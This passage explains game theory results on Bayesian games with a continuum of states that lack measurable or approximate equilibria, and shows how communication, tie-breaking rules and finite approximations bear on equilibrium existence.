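In *Games of incomplete information, ergodic theory, and the measurability of equilibria*, Robert Simon (2003) constructed a game with three players, each with two actions, that has no equilibrium in measurable rules. The state is a sequence of the letters a and b that runs endlessly in both directions, and a fair coin determines each letter. Player One cannot tell a sequence from its mirror image about position 0. Players Two and Three cannot tell a sequence from its mirror image about the point halfway between positions 0 and 1.

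Each player therefore considers only two sequences possible. But reflecting a sequence about one point and then the other shifts it by one place. When the players reason about what the others might believe, and what the others might believe about them, they consider an endless chain of shifted and reflected copies of the true sequence.

The payoffs are a version of matching pennies in which Player One wants to differ from the other two. In the equilibria where the players randomise, Simon summarises the behaviour of Players Two and Three at a state $x$ by a number $f(x)$. To keep Player One indifferent, this number must satisfy

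$$f(x)+f(Tx)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the letter at position 0 is a}\\-1&\text{if it is b,}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ shifts the sequence by one place. Two shifts therefore change $f$ by 2 with probability 1/4, by −2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise not at all. Along the chain, $f$ follows a random walk, which drifts ever further from its starting point.

A measurable $f$ can't behave like this. For some $M$, it would lie between $-M$ and $M$ with probability at least 90%. Shifting a random sequence doesn't change its probabilities, so the same bounds would hold with the same probability at every point on the chain. The values at any two points, however far apart, would then differ by at most $2M$ with probability at least 80%, which is false for a random walk. Simon uses other arguments from the same branch of mathematics to rule out the remaining equilibria, in which actions mostly alternate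 along the chain.

Simon also proves that the players have an equilibrium on each chain separately. An equilibrium can be picked for every chain, but there are uncountably many chains, and the combined rules are not measurable. The proof that these rules exist uses the axiom of choice, which led Simon to call existence here as much a philosophical issue as a mathematical one.

His game still has approximate equilibria. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, removed these too, using only two players with two actions each. He adapted a game by Yehuda Levy about an endless succession of generations. The types belong to numbered stages, which alternate between the players, and each type has an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. A type's payoff depends on what one type at the next stage does, namely the one whose sequence is the same with its first sign removed:

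| First sign | Own action | Payoff if the next type goes up | Payoff if the next type goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus | up | 1 | 0 |
| plus | down | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| minus | up | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| minus | down | 1 | 0 |

A type whose sequence starts with a plus wants to copy the next type, and one whose sequence starts with a minus wants to do the opposite. A plus type is willing to randomise only if the next type goes up with probability exactly 0.3, and a minus type only if that probability is 0.7, so in both cases the next type must also randomise. Two types that differ only in their first sign respond to the same next type, so at most one of them can be indifferent. The share of types that randomise at any stage is therefore at most half the share at the next stage. Repeating this argument over all later stages shows that almost no type randomises.

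Each minus sign then reverses the action, so changing any single sign in a type's sequence, however far along, should change what the type does. But one can approximate any measurable rule as closely as one likes by a rule that depends on only finitely many signs. Changing a later sign doesn't change the action such a rule gives, so the rule would be wrong about half the time. Each mistake lowers the payoff by a fixed amount, so a similar argument works if every type may fall short of its best payoff by some small $\varepsilon$. The 2014 journal version also constructs another game with no equilibrium, even in non-measurable rules.

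Hellman's result requires every type to play nearly optimally. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, point out that his game has approximate equilibria if each player only has to play nearly optimally on average, before learning its type. In the version above, each stage is half as likely as the one before. All types from some late stage onwards can go up, and the earlier types can respond optimally. The late types may do worse as a result, but they are so rare that this barely affects the average.

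Simon and Tomkowicz compare such a set of careless types to a firewall. In their own three-player game, what a player does at one state depends on behaviour at two other states, each of which depends on two more. This branching rules out a small firewall. They prove that under any measurable rules, some player could gain more than 1/1000 on average by deviating. This gain is tiny in a game with payoffs in the hundreds, but it means that measurable rules cannot approximate an equilibrium arbitrarily closely.

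In all these games, the players' information violates Milgrom and Weber's condition, since one player's type leaves only a few possibilities for another's, or even determines it. The action sets are finite, so compactness and continuity in the actions hold. Hellman and Levy (2017), in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*, group together all states that the players' beliefs about each other connect, like the chains in Simon's game. They show that whenever no measurable function can give every group its own label, there are beliefs and payoffs with the same groups for which no equilibrium exists.

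### When messages supply what is missing

Auctions have discontinuous payoffs because raising a bid slightly can turn a tie into a win. In *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information*, Jackson, Leo Simon and colleagues (2002) treat the tie-breaking rule as part of the solution. They let players announce their private information, which the rule can use.

In their main example, two bidders submit sealed bids for one object, and the higher bidder gets it and pays that bid. Each bidder $i$ has a type $t_i$, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The object is worth $5+t_i-4t_j$ to bidder $i$, where $t_j$ is the other bidder's type, so winning against a higher type is worth less. If a coin toss decides ties, there is no equilibrium. For instance, suppose both always bid 3.5. Winning for certain at that price would be worth $t_i-\tfrac12$ on average,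 and a tie is worth half as much. A bidder whose type is above 1/2 would therefore rather bid slightly more, and one whose type is below 1/2 would rather lose.

The auction does have an equilibrium if bids must be in whole cents. (The solutions here and in the next paragraph are worked illustrations, not the paper's.) Bidders with types below about 0.515 bid 3.50, the others bid 3.51, and a coin toss decides ties. As the smallest unit of money shrinks, the threshold approaches 1/2 and both bids approach 3.5. In the limit the bids are equal, so they no longer show which bidder has the high type.

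A message can carry the same information. Let both bidders bid 3.5 and tell the auctioneer whether their type is "high" (at least 1/2) or "low". A high type beats a low one, and a coin toss decides between two bidders who say the same thing. If the other bidder is truthful, a bidder of type $t$ expects

$$\tfrac14t+\tfrac18\ \text{ from saying "low"},\qquad \tfrac34t-\tfrac18\ \text{ from saying "high"}.$$

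Saying "high" is better exactly when $t$ is above 1/2, so both bidders tell the truth. Bidding slightly more than 3.5 would guarantee a win but yield less than $t-\tfrac12$, which is worse than the truthful payoff for every type. Bidding less would yield 0, which is also worse. Bidders pay nothing to send messages, but the messages aren't cheap talk in the strict sense because they help determine who gets the object.

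The original article claimed that this auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores types. Andreas Blume found a counterexample, which Jackson and colleagues (2004) report in a supplement to their correction. If bidder 1 wins every tie, there is an equilibrium in which bidder 2 always bids 3.5, while bidder 1 bids 3.5 with a type of at least 1/2 and slightly less otherwise. The claim still holds for rules that give both bidders some chance of winning a tie. To restore it for all rules that ignore types, Jackson and colleagues add a small chance of a second object to the auction, which makes bidders care about their exact bids even when they expect to lose the first.

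In a signalling game, an informed sender takes an action that a receiver sees before responding, as with the degree in the hiring game. Manelli (1996), in *Cheap Talk and Sequential Equilibria in Signaling Games*, shows that well-behaved signalling games with infinitely many actions may have no sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each rule is optimal in every context, given beliefs that fit the other agents' rules. Adding cheap talk in the strict sense guarantees that a sequential equilibrium exists.

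The reason is much the same as in the auction. Suppose a worker chooses how long to study, and the firm sees the exact length before offering one of two jobs. If study time comes in whole days, one type might study for 1,000 days and another for 1,001, and the firm could offer them different jobs. As the unit of time shrinks, the two lengths may converge, and a firm that sees only the length can no longer respond differently to the two types. With cheap talk, both types can study for the same time and say which type they are. If each type preferred its own choice to the other's when the units were small, neither gains in the limit by claiming to be the other.

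Iorio and Manelli (1993), in *Sequential Equilibria and Cheap Talk in Infinite Signaling Games. Part 1*, show that the limit of equilibrium outcomes is itself an equilibrium outcome whenever some decision rules in the infinite game can produce it. Adding cheap talk ensures that such rules exist. Manelli also shows that tiny differences in the signal can almost replace cheap talk. If every signal has others arbitrarily close to it, agents can use these differences to approximate any sequential equilibrium outcome of the game with cheap talk, provided that each accepts a payoff slightly below the optimum.

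### Finite approximations

Real bids come in cents and real measurements have limited precision, so an infinite game is often a simplified model of a large finite one. Hellman quotes Roger Myerson, who writes in his textbook that infinite type sets are often easier to analyse than large finite ones. Hellman also warns modellers not to assume that the infinite model has an equilibrium.

Every finite version of a game with perfect recall has an equilibrium, but these equilibria need not converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game. In the number-naming game, the equilibrium "both name $K$" has no limit as $K$ grows. One can approximate an infinite game by rounding each agent's observations and actions ever more finely. Any limit of the resulting equilibria is an equilibrium of the infinite game if the action sets are compact, payoffs are continuous and information satisfies Milgrom and Weber's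 condition.

Without the condition on information, the limit may require coordination that the agents can't achieve alone. Carbonell-Nicolau (2021) proves that if types and actions are compact and payoffs are continuous in the actions, limits of equilibria from finite approximations are communication equilibria of the infinite game, but generally not Nash equilibria. For example, in the limit, the agents who match on the $n$th digit of $x$ both choose heads half the time and both choose tails half the time, whatever $x$ is. No pair of separate decision rules can produce this, but a mediator could by tossing a coin and telling both agents the result.

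An equilibrium of a very fine approximation may not be even approximately optimal in the infinite game. Rules that depend on finitely many digits or signs are always measurable, so if the players in Simon and Tomkowicz's game followed such rules, at least one of them could gain more than 1/1000 by deviating, however fine the approximation.
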